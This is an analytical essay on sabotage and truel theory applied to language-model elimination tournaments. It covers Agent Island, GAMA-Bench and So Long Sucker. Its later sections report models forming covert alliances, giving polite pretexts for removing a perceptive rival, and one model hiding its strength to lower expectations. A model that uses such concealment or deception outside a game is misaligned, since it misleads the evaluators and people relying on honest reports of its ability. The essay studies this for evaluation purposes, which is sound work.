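A player gives up more by hiding its strength when early performance counts towards the result. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a review of the economics of sabotage, covers this case. In the models it reviews, each contestant can work to improve its own result or try to damage a rival's. With three or more contestants, the most able one usually suffers the most damage, for much the same reason as in a truel.

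In *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010), three players compete over two rounds, and anyone who leads going into the second becomes the main target of sabotage. Players who start level therefore do no productive work in the first round. *Rational self-sabotage* (Gürtler and Münster, 2013) adds the assumption that players also suffer psychologically when others sabotage them. In that model, players help their rivals early on and even damage their own results. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that such behaviour makes sense only while nobody can build an unbeatable lead before the last round. If a player can build such a lead, it should do so.

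Elimination games like the one in *Agent Island* keep no running score, so a player loses no points by holding back, but it may lose influence. In the truel, A can waste its shots at little risk because B and C are already fighting each other. In a game played through conversation, a player that says little gives up its main way of directing votes towards somebody else. It may also struggle at the end, when it has to tell a jury of eliminated players why it deserves to win.

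Winning also makes strength harder to hide. If a player wins 63.5% of its games against the same two rivals, they will soon stop thinking it is the weakest. Anonymous names, such as those in *Agent Island*, prevent a player's reputation from carrying over to the next game, but rivals might still recognize the player by how it talks.

### Why multiplayer games offer less protection

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) explains that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a value, a result that each side can guarantee itself on average whatever its opponent does. No strategy gives a player the same protection against two rivals who combine. In the random truel, for example, A chooses the best possible target and still comes last.

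In a multiplayer game, it isn't clear what it means for one player to play well independently of the others. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, so players who each work one out separately will probably end up unevenly spaced.

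Skill can still improve results without guaranteeing them. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus consistently beat elite professionals at six-player poker with a strategy that didn't adapt to their habits. But poker forbids collusion, while social deduction games are built around talking and voting together, so alliances are a much greater threat to the leader.

The logic of the truel applies to social deduction games when four conditions hold: rivals can tell who is strong, only one player can win, voters can agree on a target, and the leader isn't too far ahead.

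### Can rivals tell who is strong?

Players cannot gang up on the strongest if they don't know who that is. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) suggests that firms could make better promotion decisions by separating candidates so that they don't know one another well enough to identify the most dangerous rival. Hiding the interim standings has a similar effect. *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) shows that hiding them removes the extra penalty for taking an early lead, and reports supporting experimental evidence.

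Players in an elimination game judge each other's strength over several rounds of conversations and speeches. They may judge badly, since a fluent speaker isn't necessarily a good strategist. If they do, they will often target the wrong player, which helps the strongest one.

In Werewolf, players are trying to work out who is on which side. A sharp, persuasive speaker might be a skilled villager or a skilled werewolf, so other players may mistake skill for guilt. A strong villager could suffer for it even though no villager means to target strong players.

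### Who gets the prize?

Elimination games meet the single-winner condition, so any strong rival who stays in is a threat, and allies become opponents by the end.

They also give power to players who can no longer win, often called kingmakers. A kingmaker decides which of the others wins, but its own result doesn't change, so it may act on a grudge or out of loyalty. *Agent Island* builds this into the rules by letting the five eliminated players choose between the two finalists. They could vote against a strong player who voted them out, or for one whose play they admired. The theory of the truel doesn't predict which, because a player who drops out of a truel can no longer affect the outcome.

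Hidden-role team games don't meet the condition. Villagers win together, so a villager has no reason to remove a strong teammate. Hughes and colleagues note that players in fixed teams don't have to choose their allies. Villagers still have to deduce who their allies are.

The werewolves have good reason to kill the strongest villager, but this alone shouldn't make strength a handicap. Suppose a game has no special roles, and a strong villager has five average teammates. If the werewolves kill the strong villager first, five average players are left. If a weak villager had been there instead, the werewolves would have killed an average player, leaving four average players and the weak one, which is a worse team. The strong villager may die before its skill shows, but having it on the team does the other villagers no harm.

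The best target is sometimes a team's weakest member rather than its strongest. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model in which a team does best to sabotage only its opponents' weakest member, if the opponents depend on one another's work and extra effort brings diminishing returns. Werewolves might similarly prefer to keep a confused villager alive and steer suspicion towards it.

### Can voters agree on a target?

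Unlike a shooter in a truel, a voter needs others to help eliminate a player. In a seven-player elimination game, fairly few allies are enough. If three players agree to vote against player A and the other four vote at random, A is eliminated about 97% of the time, because the random votes are rarely concentrated on anyone else.

But forming even a small alliance takes trust. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player game called Matching, in which each player picks one of two actions. If only two players match, they split the prize and the third gets nothing. If all three match, they split it equally. Suppose one player always picks the same action. The other two could both switch and take half the prize each, but whoever switches alone gets nothing. When Hughes and colleagues had two programs learn separately, by trial and error, to play against such a player, the programs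 nearly always ended up copying that player and took a third each.

Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random and found such a dilemma in 54% of them. In another game modelled on economic competition, learning programs did better once they could make enforceable contracts with each other.

Language models can at least discuss a plan before voting. In *Agent Island* they do this in private conversations, but each then votes privately and cannot check its partner's ballot before casting its own. A player unsure whether its partner will follow through may instead vote with the majority it expects, even if the target is weak.

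In Werewolf, the werewolves can agree most easily, because they know each other and choose their victim in private. The villagers have to agree in public, with werewolves taking part. If they combine against a strong villager, they are probably helping the werewolves.

### Is the leader too far ahead?

A sufficiently accurate player still wins most truels, and Münster finds a similar limit in the model of workplace promotion. Each of three or more contestants can damage the others' output, and each does the most damage to the rival most likely to win. In the simplest version, everyone ends up with the same chance of promotion, regardless of ability, because as long as one rival has a better chance than another, a contestant gains by shifting some of the damage towards the stronger candidate.

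This equalises the contestants' chances but doesn't reverse their order, probably because sabotage comes in small amounts, so rivals can ease off once the leader is no longer ahead. Elimination games are closer to the truel because a vote, like a bullet, removes a player entirely. They could therefore reduce the best player's chances more severely.

In one of Münster's examples, a strong contestant faces two weaker ones. Sabotage can equalize their chances of winning only if work and sabotage take a weaker contestant at most 1.6 times as much effort as they take the strong one. Above that ratio, the strong contestant wins most often, even though both rivals sabotage only that contestant.

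It is harder to say how large a lead would be safe in an elimination game. In a truel, the best shot can hit a rival before either rival hits it. A player facing a hostile majority of voters can only try to persuade them, and a big lead may make it easier for the others to agree to vote it out. But a player who is far ahead at persuasion may be able to stop the majority from forming. In a team game, a very strong player may dominate the debate, but the result still depends heavily on its role and teammates.

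Elimination games can therefore meet all four conditions, at least when the players read each other well and nobody is overwhelmingly persuasive. Hidden-role team games may meet some of them, but they lack the single prize that gives every player a reason to turn on the strongest player. This makes the truel a much better guide to elimination games than to hidden-role team games.

### Is avoiding attack part of the skill?

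A serious objection is that none of this is a distortion. The strategic part of a truel is getting the others to shoot at someone else, rather than aiming well, and a player that manages it deserves to win. Likewise, a model that impresses everyone in the first round of an elimination game and is eliminated in the second has misread the game. On this view, its low win rate is accurate, and the player that kept quiet and won was the better strategist.

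Work on multiplayer games gives some support for judging play by win rate. Hughes and colleagues argue that success in games with more than two players depends on adapting to the others rather than on making oneself impossible to exploit. Brown and Sandholm found no convincing theoretical standard of good play for six-player poker, so they aimed to beat strong human opponents consistently. If there is no better standard, it seems odd to fault a win rate for measuring only winning.

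The objection is right if an evaluator wants to know which model will win the next elimination game against the same opponents. In that case, the win rate is the right measure, and skill at avoiding attack should count.

This argument is less convincing as a defence of win rates as a measure of strategic capability in general, partly because a player can attract attacks without making any mistake. In the ordinary truel, everyone knows the accuracies, so A cannot hide its accuracy, and it has no way to persuade its rivals not to shoot at it. The same would apply to a language model whose rivals recognised its name and voted it out before it had done anything.

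Whether hiding strength pays also depends on the opponents. If A wastes its shots until two players remain, it wins 61.0% of the time against rivals who target the strongest player and mistake A for the weakest. Against rivals who pick targets at random, A wins only 30.5% of the time this way, compared with 46.6% if it aims at B as usual. A high win rate may therefore reflect a habit that happens to suit those particular opponents.

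An evaluator may also care more about one of the abilities behind winning, such as detecting lies, or about how a model would perform when opponents can't ally against it. Münster makes a similar point about promotions, which may go to the best saboteur when the firm wanted the best worker. An evaluator choosing by win rate in the ordinary truel would pick C. If the real task were a negotiation with a single opponent, and negotiating skill worked like accuracy in a duel, C would lose to A two times out of three.

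## Whom people and language models target in experiments and game shows

In a truel, the most accurate player is at a disadvantage because rivals recognise and target that player. Economists have tested how reliably people do this in the laboratory and on a television quiz show, and computer scientists have run a similar shooting game with language models.

### A truel among students

Castanheira, Huck and colleagues (2020), in *How Trump Triumphed*, had 129 students in Berlin play a truel, a three-player duel, on computers. Each player fired one bullet, all at the same time, nobody could pass, and the survivors split €15 equally. The students knew each player's accuracy, chose a target for each of the three roles, and learned the results only at the end. In the basic version, the accuracies were 60% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C.

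When everyone fires one shot at the same time, hitting a rival doesn't protect the shooter and only reduces the number of people who share the prize. Each player should therefore aim at the rival who would otherwise be more likely to survive, and a rival's accuracy is not in itself a reason to shoot them. The students still aimed at the more accurate of their two rivals about two-thirds of the time (69% as A, 66% as B and 67% as C).

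Aiming at the more accurate rival could be good play, since the game has an equilibrium in which the players randomise and A, B and C aim at that rival 67%, 80% and 67% of the time. But a second part of the experiment suggests that students simply tend to aim at the more accurate rival. Each student played B against two computer opponents whose targets were announced in advance, and A had a 25% chance of dropping out without being hit. The computers' targets determined whether B's best choice was A or C. In the two cases where it was A, 70% and 62% of the students aimed at A, compared with 61% and 56% in the two cases where it was C.

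Even this imperfect targeting hurts the best shot, A. If three players chose targets at the rates seen in the basic version, A could expect 28% of the prize, B 29% and C 41%. If they all chose by coin toss, A could expect 35%, B 33% and C 30%. The effect depends on the rules, because a single shot gives a skilled player little chance to benefit from its accuracy. In a random truel with the same accuracies, where players keep shooting until one is left, A would still win most often if one hit in three went to the wrong rival.

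Castanheira and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when a player seems likely to fail unaided. They varied A's chance of dropping out by itself and left everything else alone:

| Chance that A drops out unaided | B aims at A | C aims at A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 67% |
| 25% | 68% | 53% |
| 70% | 45% | 41% |

In the last row, B and C should never aim at A, since a bullet fired at A is probably wasted. The half of the students who had chosen best against the computers came closer to this, aiming at A 25% of the time as B and 22% as C, compared with 64% and 59% for the other half.

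A player can therefore be safer when its rivals expect it to collapse. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, a player with an accuracy of 35% faces rivals with accuracies of 55% and 45%. When the player's chance of collapse passes 35%, its chance of surviving jumps from about 36% to 65%, because the rival that had been shooting at it starts shooting at the other rival instead. Castanheira and colleagues add that the rivals only need to believe the collapse is likely. A strong player that others wrongly expect to fail would get the same protection and keep its strength.

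They suggest that this happened in the 2016 Republican primaries, where many of Donald Trump's rivals expected his campaign to collapse. They counted television advertisements in seven states and found that Trump was among the least attacked candidates before the first three contests, although he led the polls. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because they counted any advertisement that mentioned a rival as an attack, and campaigns choose their targets for many other reasons, such as competing for the same voters.

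### Early votes on *The Weakest Link*

On the quiz show *The Weakest Link*, players have a reason to keep strong rivals, at least for a while. In the British daytime version, nine strangers take turns answering general knowledge questions, and a run of correct answers adds money to a common prize. After each of seven rounds, they vote out one contestant in secret and without discussion. The last two play a short quiz against each other, and the winner takes the whole prize.

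A weak contestant costs everyone money in the early rounds. By the end, most of the prize has accumulated, and strong contestants are the most likely to win it. One might therefore expect players to remove weak contestants early and strong ones late.

Pogrebna and Blavatskyy (2009), in *Coordination, Focal Points and Voting in Strategic Situations*, tested this on 100 episodes from 2005, with 900 contestants and 4,200 votes. They ranked contestants by their share of correct answers so far, giving more weight to later rounds. The first half of the prediction holds. In 73 of the 100 first rounds, one contestant received at least three more votes than anybody else, and in 66 of those 73, that contestant was the lowest-ranked.

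The contestants managed this without talking to one another, which is relevant to whether voters can agree on a target. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy attribute this to a focal point, a choice that stands out so clearly that everyone expects everyone else to make it. The show's title names the weakest player as the target, and the host repeats the message before each vote. A focal point could presumably also lead voters to target the strongest player if a game's instructions drew attention to the biggest threat.

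Contestants agreed less on whom to vote out as the game went on. By the fifth round, they voted someone out by such a margin in only 19 episodes, and in 12 of those they voted out the weakest contestant.

### The last vote

The final vote, with three contestants left, is the part of the show most like a truel. Each of the two weaker players would rather face the other in the final, and their two votes are enough to remove the strongest.

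The other two contestants both voted against the strongest player in only 23% of episodes, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Two contestants voted against the second-ranked player in 32% of episodes and against the weakest in 37%. In the remaining 8%, each contestant received one vote. After ties were settled, the strongest player had reached the final in 76 of the 100 episodes, compared with about 67 if contestants had been eliminated at random.

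Late in the game, lower-ranked players still attracted more votes than higher-ranked ones, but the preference for removing them was much weaker. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy estimated that the effect of a contestant's rank on the votes against them fell by more than two-thirds between the first round and the last.

The behaviour of second-ranked contestants is the most puzzling. They had only a 23% chance of winning the prize if the weakest player left, but they voted against the strongest player just 38% of the time. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy suggest that these contestants overestimated their chances in the final, or perhaps didn't want to look bad on national television by voting out the best player. The size of the prize may also have influenced their votes, because the two finalists have one more round to add money, and the show triples whatever they bank.

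Février and Linnemer (2001), in *Strengths of the "Weakest Link"*, found even less evidence that contestants in France turned against strong players late in the game. They watched all 36 episodes from the summer of 2001, with 324 contestants. The best performer in the round was never voted out in the first two rounds, and was voted out in only five of the 36 last votes. In two of those five cases, all three players had answered equally well. The worst performer was voted out in 21 of the last votes. French contestants had an extra reason to do well, since the best performer in each round decided any tied vote.

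In most rounds, the British contestants were more likely to vote against someone who had voted against them earlier. They also punished players who had lost the team money by failing to bank it before a wrong answer. In a truel, even a mild grudge could change the weakest player's target.

Studies of the American version looked for prejudice among contestants. According to Pogrebna and Blavatskyy, Levitt found limited signs that some contestants discriminated against Hispanic and elderly players, and Antonovics and colleagues found that women tended to vote against men in the early rounds. Pogrebna and Blavatskyy found no consistent gender bias in Britain.

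In the laboratory, the Berlin students usually targeted the more accurate rival, while the quiz show contestants mostly targeted the weaker one, even when this left them facing somebody who would probably beat them. The students had a table of exact accuracies on the screen, no shared prize to build up, and no audience. The contestants had watched each other answer questions for seven rounds while a host kept telling them to remove the weakest.

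In both settings, players could see each other's strength. Neither study compares players who know their rivals' records with players who don't. That comparison would show more directly how much a reputation for strength attracts attacks.

### Did contestants hide what they knew?

A contestant who expects the others to vote out the strongest player has an incentive to answer incorrectly. Février and Linnemer's simplified model of the game has two equilibria. In one, everybody expects the best player to be voted out, so nobody answers correctly and the prize stays at zero. In the other, everybody expects the weakest player to be voted out, so they all answer as well as they can.

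French contestants were clearly not in the first equilibrium. They answered 62% of the questions correctly, and the winners took home about 29,000 francs on average. Février and Linnemer conclude that the contestants answered truthfully. But the 62% average doesn't by itself rule out that a few strong players occasionally answered wrong on purpose, because a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the player knew the right one.

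Pogrebna and Blavatskyy reach the same conclusion by considering incentives. Weak players were at least as likely to be removed as strong ones, even in the last vote, so strong contestants had no apparent reason to pretend to be weak. This is a good argument that pretending would not have helped them, but players can misjudge what will help, as the second-ranked contestants apparently did.

In their records, the share of wrong answers among contestants who lasted through all seven voting rounds rose from 9% in the first round to 40% in the seventh. The host tells the players that the questions get harder, which is a much more likely explanation than players hiding their ability. But a player trying to look weak before the last votes would also make more mistakes towards the end. A better check would use questions of known difficulty and see whether anybody suddenly improved in the final quiz,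 after the voting has ended.

Contestants also seem to have exaggerated their ability. Economists who studied when players chose to bank money found that a better strategy would have raised average earnings by at least 17%. Their results suggested that contestants were trying to look better than they were, rather than being overconfident. Exaggerating ability makes sense on a show that mostly removes weak players, whereas a truel rewards hiding it. Whether players hide strength or show it off seems to depend on whom they expect the others to attack.

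### Language models in a ten-player shoot-out

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested targeting in language models more directly. Its collection of eight games, GAMA-Bench, includes Battle Royale, which extends the truel to ten players. All ten are copies of the same model, so no player can recognise a rival by name or style. Their hit rates rise from 35% to 80% in steps of five percentage points, and they shoot in that order, worst first. Each player aims to be the last survivor, has unlimited ammunition and may miss on purpose.

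The score is roughly the percentage of moves in which a player aims at the most accurate rival still in the game. Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, running each game five times. These are most of their scores:

| Model | Battle Royale score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.8 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 36.0 |
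| GPT-3.5 (three versions) | 19.5 to 35.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.6 |

A player shooting at random would pick the most accurate rival one time in nine at the start and one time in two with three players left, so the models at the bottom of the table are hard to tell from random shooters. Those at the top aimed at the strongest rival more consistently than the Berlin students did. All these models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as evidence that models with greater general ability targeted the strongest rival more often. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 26 points either way for Llama 3.1 70B.

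Instructions may matter too. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a selfish and greedy assistant, which markedly lowered its scores in every game except Battle Royale.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean good play, because aiming at the strongest player is not always the best move. With more than three players, a self-interested player often does better by aiming elsewhere, as Archetti showed for the random truel. A deliberate miss also doesn't raise the score, even though it can be the best move when players take turns.

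Huang and colleagues describe an example of this from a game played by GPT-3.5. Three players were left, with hit rates of 65%, 70% and 80%, and the weakest used its turn to shoot at the strongest. Huang and colleagues call this a mistake because the weakest player should have missed on purpose and let the other two fight. If the other two aim at each other, missing on purpose gives the weakest player about a 72% chance of winning, compared with about 39% for shooting at the strongest. But the scoring rule counts shooting at the strongest as correct, so a model that missed on purpose would have lost points.

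### Knowing the puzzle and playing the game

Newer models give the textbook answer to the puzzle. Opper's *AI Roundtable*, a web page on which several models debate a question, posed it to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro, using Carter's accuracies and firing order. All five recommended a deliberate miss and correctly gave the chance of winning as 25/63, or 39.7%. The models produced the published answers after receiving one another's reasoning, but each answer described the model's position as unchanged.

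The models were less reliable when they calculated the alternative, shooting at the perfect marksman. GPT-5.4 gave the weakest player a 71/189 (37.6%) chance of winning, while Grok and Gemini gave the correct answer, 59/189 (31.2%). GPT-5.4's figure would be correct if the weakest player won the final duel just by surviving the opponent's first shot. But it would still have to hit that opponent, so its chance of winning the duel is only 1/7. The mistake didn't change the recommendation, but it could have in a closer case.

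The models also disagreed about later turns. Grok said that the weakest player should keep missing on purpose while all three are alive. Claude advised aiming at the strongest remaining opponent on every turn after the first. In the original puzzle the disagreement makes no difference, because one player never misses, so all three can't survive a full rotation. With the hit rates of 65%, 70% and 80% from the Battle Royale game, all three would sometimes survive one, and following Claude's rule would then be the same mistake that GPT-3.5 made.

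These results are unsurprising because the truel is a famous puzzle. *The Three-Way Duel* (2026), a short history of it written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, points out that the rules differ between variants. A model trained on so much writing about the truel could give the right answer without working it out, and might not recognise the same situation in a game about votes or alliances.

Changing the players' accuracies would be an easy way to test whether a model only remembers the famous solution. With the earlier example of 10%, 20% and 100%, the weakest player should shoot at the perfect marksman, but a model relying on memory would still recommend a deliberate miss. An evaluator could also replace the guns with something unfamiliar, such as three firms that can each try to drive one rival out of business, and have the model play the game instead of asking what it would do.

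## Elimination tournaments in which every model plays for itself

*Agent Island*, which Murphy published in May 2026, is the closest language models have come to playing truels in large numbers. Seven anonymous players vote one another out until two remain, and the eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy ran 999 games, each with seven different models drawn from a pool of 49.

### The newest models won most often

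GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players were equally skilled. The table gives the results for ten of the models, with Murphy's skill estimates from the Plackett–Luce model.

| Model | Games | Wins | Win rate | Skill number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 152 | 68 | 45% | 5.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 249 | 77 | 31% | 3.10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 246 | 69 | 28% | 2.86 |
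| GPT-5.4 | 254 | 68 | 27% | 2.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 268 | 58 | 22% | 2.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 272 | 44 | 16% | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 275 | 37 | 13% | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.20 | 278 | 32 | 12% | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 289 | 22 | 8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 52 | 2 | 4% | 0.26 |

GPT-5.5 must owe its lead partly to avoiding elimination, not only to good closing speeches. A model has to survive all five votes before it can win, so GPT-5.5 must have reached the final in at least 45% of its games. If the other models had voted at random, it would have reached the final in 29%, so on average they voted it out less often than they would have at random.

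The rest of the ranking also suggests that more capable models do better in the game. A model's version number is a crude measure of its general ability, but it doesn't depend on the game. Claude Opus 4.7 finished above 4.6, which finished above 4.5, and the main Claude Sonnet, GLM and Grok models also finished in order of release, with the newest highest. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5.2 finishing above GPT-5.4, but the uncertainty in those two skill numbers is larger than the gap between them.

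This is good evidence against the strong form of the claim, that the best player wins least often, at least for this game and these models.

### What the result leaves open

Murphy's players didn't know who they were facing. A rival could recognise GPT-5.5 as dangerous only from its speeches and private messages in that game. So the result might mean that models don't target strong players, or only that they can't identify them. Repeating the game with real names, or with each player's past record visible, would help distinguish these explanations.

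GPT-5.5 may also have been too far ahead for the others to stop. Its skill number was nearly five times its opponents' average of about 1.2, weighted by games played. In a random truel, the most accurate shooter wins more often than the least accurate once it is about 2.4 times as accurate. This is only a loose comparison, because accuracy in a truel is known in advance, while Murphy's skill numbers are calculated from the results. Still, the theory predicts the most trouble for players who are only slightly better than their rivals, so a model this far ahead is a poor test of it.

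The weak form, that win rates shrink or reorder the true differences in skill, remains unanswered. Murphy's head-to-head figures, in which GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.2 64% of the time and DeepSeek R1 96% of the time, are predictions from the seven-player results, because no two models ever played alone. These predictions require assuming that the odds between two models don't depend on who else is playing, but under the weak form they do.

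Suppose GPT-5.5's rivals recognised and removed it in one game out of five. It would then have had to win 56% of the remaining games to win 45% overall. Its skill number without the alliances would be nearly 9, and its predicted win rate against GPT-5.2 would be about 74%. The two cases can't be distinguished from the overall win rates.

Murphy also describes the games as low-stakes, because the models receive no explicit reward for winning, and warns that the models might behave differently if the stakes were higher.

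### Jurors who favour their own developer's models

Murphy's scoring does not correct for jurors' bias towards models from their own developer. In finals between models from different developers, a juror was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from its own developer (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. It was 10.4 points for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's, but none of these three estimates is clearly different from zero.

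The jurors saw only anonymous names, so they were presumably responding to how the finalists wrote or argued. Models from the same developer may simply prefer similar speeches.

Murphy writes that these results "call into question the model we use for scoring". They matter particularly here because the top four models all came from OpenAI. But the effect looks too small to explain GPT-5.5's lead. OpenAI's models filled about 21% of all seats, so an OpenAI finalist could expect about one of the five jurors to be an OpenAI model too. In an otherwise even final, that juror's vote decides the result only when the other four split two to two, which happens 37.5% of the time. A bias of 15.7 percentage points in that vote therefore adds about six percentage points to the finalist's chance of winning.

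Murphy estimates that jurors from other developers also backed OpenAI finalists about 61% of the time. Models may also favour others from the same developer during the five elimination votes, but Murphy doesn't report testing this. If they do, the bias could be larger than it appears from the finals.

### The reasons players give for their votes

In the game that Murphy excerpts, the players mostly say they are voting against weakness. In the first round, two players privately agree not to vote against each other, and one then proposes that they both vote against whoever gives the "weakest/most evasive pitch". Both vote against the same player, one for adding the least substance and the other for coasting on what everyone else had said.

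This is much closer to the early rounds of *The Weakest Link* than to a truel, although removing a weak player here doesn't increase anyone's prize money. Players who barely know one another may simply find it easy to agree on voting out someone who gave a weak speech.

The third round is harder to interpret. Five players were left, and one of them, QSZX, said in its speech that two rivals had used nearly the same words about whom to vote against, and concluded that they were coordinating. It was right, since one of the two had just told everybody that they had "explicitly aligned on a simple trigger". Those two and a third player, who had a pact with one of them, then voted QSZX out. Their stated reasons were again about quality. One called QSZX's speech the "lowest substance this round", and the others objected that it focused on alliances instead of behaviour.

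QSZX may have given a poor speech by the other players' standards, but it had also correctly worked out who was cooperating with whom, which made it dangerous to the players it had exposed. A vote against the "weakest" speech can therefore be a vote against a perceptive rival. Players have some reason to prefer the politer explanation, because the players they vote out will later judge them. In its final speech, the eventual winner told the jury that its last vote had nothing to do with "jury threat" talk, meaning talk of who would be hard to beat in front of the jury.

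QSZX's ally came closest to the logic of a truel when it voted against the player it saw as the "connective tissue" of the opposing alliance. But it may have misread the previous round, in which it believed all three members of that alliance had voted against QSZX. Its target said it had voted against another player.

The models probably failed to depose GPT-5.5 for some reason other than poor coordination. *SocialGym* (2026) examines two games in which language models vote one another out, called Survivor and Dead Last. After a player calls for a vote against a particular rival, 65% of the other players' votes go to that rival, compared with 24% by chance. The callers vote for the rival they named 83% of the time. Some of that agreement may exist before the call, since a shrewd player calls for votes it expects to win. Strong models also switch to another player's call when their own loses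 support, while weak models tend to vote for somebody nobody has named. So these models can combine against a target, but it is unclear how they choose one.

### How the logs could answer the question

One game isn't enough to measure how often players target strong opponents, but Murphy has released the logs of all 999 games. Each game has 25 elimination votes (seven in the first round, then six, five, four and three), for a total of almost 25,000. The logs include the model behind each anonymous name, the private messages, the speeches and the stated reasons for votes, as well as the models' own reasoning where their developers make it available.

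To test whether players target the strongest player, a researcher could begin with the votes and ignore what players said about them. In the first round each voter has six possible targets. If strength made no difference, the strongest player would receive, on average, one-sixth of the votes cast by the others. A higher share would mean that players target the strongest player, and a lower share that they spare it.

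The vote with three players left is worth counting separately because, as on *The Weakest Link*, it is the vote most like a truel (a three-way duel). If models understand its incentives, they should increasingly vote to eliminate strong players as the final approaches.

Such a test needs a measure of strength from outside the games. If players often voted out a strong model, its skill rating would be too low, and the votes against it would look like votes against a mediocre player. Murphy mentions the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It measures general ability rather than skill at this game, but votes in *Agent Island* can't distort it.

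Next, readers who didn't know which model wrote each one could sort the stated reasons for votes into a few kinds, such as a weak speech, a threat in the final, a rival alliance, or revenge. If votes explained as "weak speech" fell disproportionately on strong models, that would support the suspicious interpretation of QSZX's removal.

Researchers could use the same logs to check whether strong models hide their strength. They could count how often each model contradicts itself, for example by calling itself harmless in the second round and then telling the jury that it controlled the game from the start.

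### Threats and modesty in an earlier tournament

Players talked much more bluntly about strength in the logs of an older contest, *Elimination Game Benchmark*, which the programmer lechmazur ran in early 2025. The game was similar, with eight players at a time drawn from 24 models. Each round, every player made one public statement of up to 80 words, exchanged three short private messages with a partner, and voted in secret. When two players were left, the six eliminated players chose the winner.

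The scoring differs from Murphy's. It uses TrueSkill and gives partial credit for finishing places, so a model that often came second or third could rank highly without winning much. GPT-4.5 Preview came first, just ahead of a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before it answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came last. The ranking followed general ability only loosely. For example, Llama 3.3 70B finished above the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. These models are long out of date, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

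The log excerpts that lechmazur published include clear examples of truel reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to break with its closest ally because that ally was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". DeepSeek R1 urged a partner to remove a rival whose "jury appeal outweighs ours". Gemini 2.0 Flash warned another player that a third "will beat you in the final vote".

Some players also advertised themselves as unthreatening. OpenAI's o1 offered to be a dependable ally "who won't overshadow your own strategies". Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued that it was less of a danger to the others in the endgame because it had no established alliance. The clearest case is Gemini 2.0 Pro, which claimed to be "a little intimidated by the level of strategy talk already" and called itself a "go with the flow" kind of player. It later admitted to a partner that this self-description "was partly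 to lower expectations". Unless the admission was itself a way of winning the partner over, Gemini was concealing its strength, deliberately trying to look weaker in order to win.

None of this shows how common either tactic was or whether it worked. The quotations appear under the heading of entertaining text, and lechmazur chose them from thousands of messages. Gemini 2.0 Pro finished 21st of 24, so lowering expectations didn't help it much overall. Other players sometimes recognized or suspected that modesty was a tactic. Mistral Large 2 wrote of one rival that a "quiet strategy might be more dangerous than it seems". Finalists also told juries not to reward an opponent who had merely floated to the end, and players who spend the game looking harmless risk that criticism.

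The word "threat" appears often in summaries of the reasons for votes, but it is a poor guide to which models were strong. Voters removed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked third, because they considered it a strong strategist with influential alliances. They gave very similar reasons for removing Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked last. It had questioned others aggressively and, in one game, announced that it was "ready to play hard".

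A model that talks like a schemer can attract votes without having the skill to survive them. Counting mentions of "threat" as evidence that players target the strongest would give the wrong answer for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### A ranking that changed with the length of the game

John Nash, Martin Shubik and two other game theorists invented So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players lay coloured chips on shared piles and capture them. A player with no chips left is out unless a rival donates one. Players need allies to win but have to betray them eventually, because only the last player left wins.

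In January 2026, four models played the game So Long Sucker against one another: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The forum post *So Long Sucker* reports that GPT-OSS won 67% of the short games, in which each player started with three chips, but only 10% of the long ones, in which each started with seven. Gemini's win rate rose from 9% in the short games to 90% in the long ones.

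Those figures combine two changes. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives separate results for games in which the players could talk and games in which they couldn't:

| Type of game | GPT-OSS | Gemini | Kimi | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, silent | 67% | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Short, with talking | 33% | 35% | 16% | 16% |
| Long, silent | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Long, with talking | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

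The 67% comes from short games without talking and the 10% from long games with talking, although a chart above the table labels both as talking. From short to long games, GPT-OSS's win rate fell from 67% to 20% without talking and from 33% to 10% with it. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a later account by the same project, uses the figures for games without talking throughout.

There were also few long games. The percentages are consistent with 43 games of each short type and ten of each long type, which would make the 10% a single win. A fall from 14 wins in 43 games to one in ten could easily be luck. The fall in the silent games and Gemini's rise are harder to attribute to chance.

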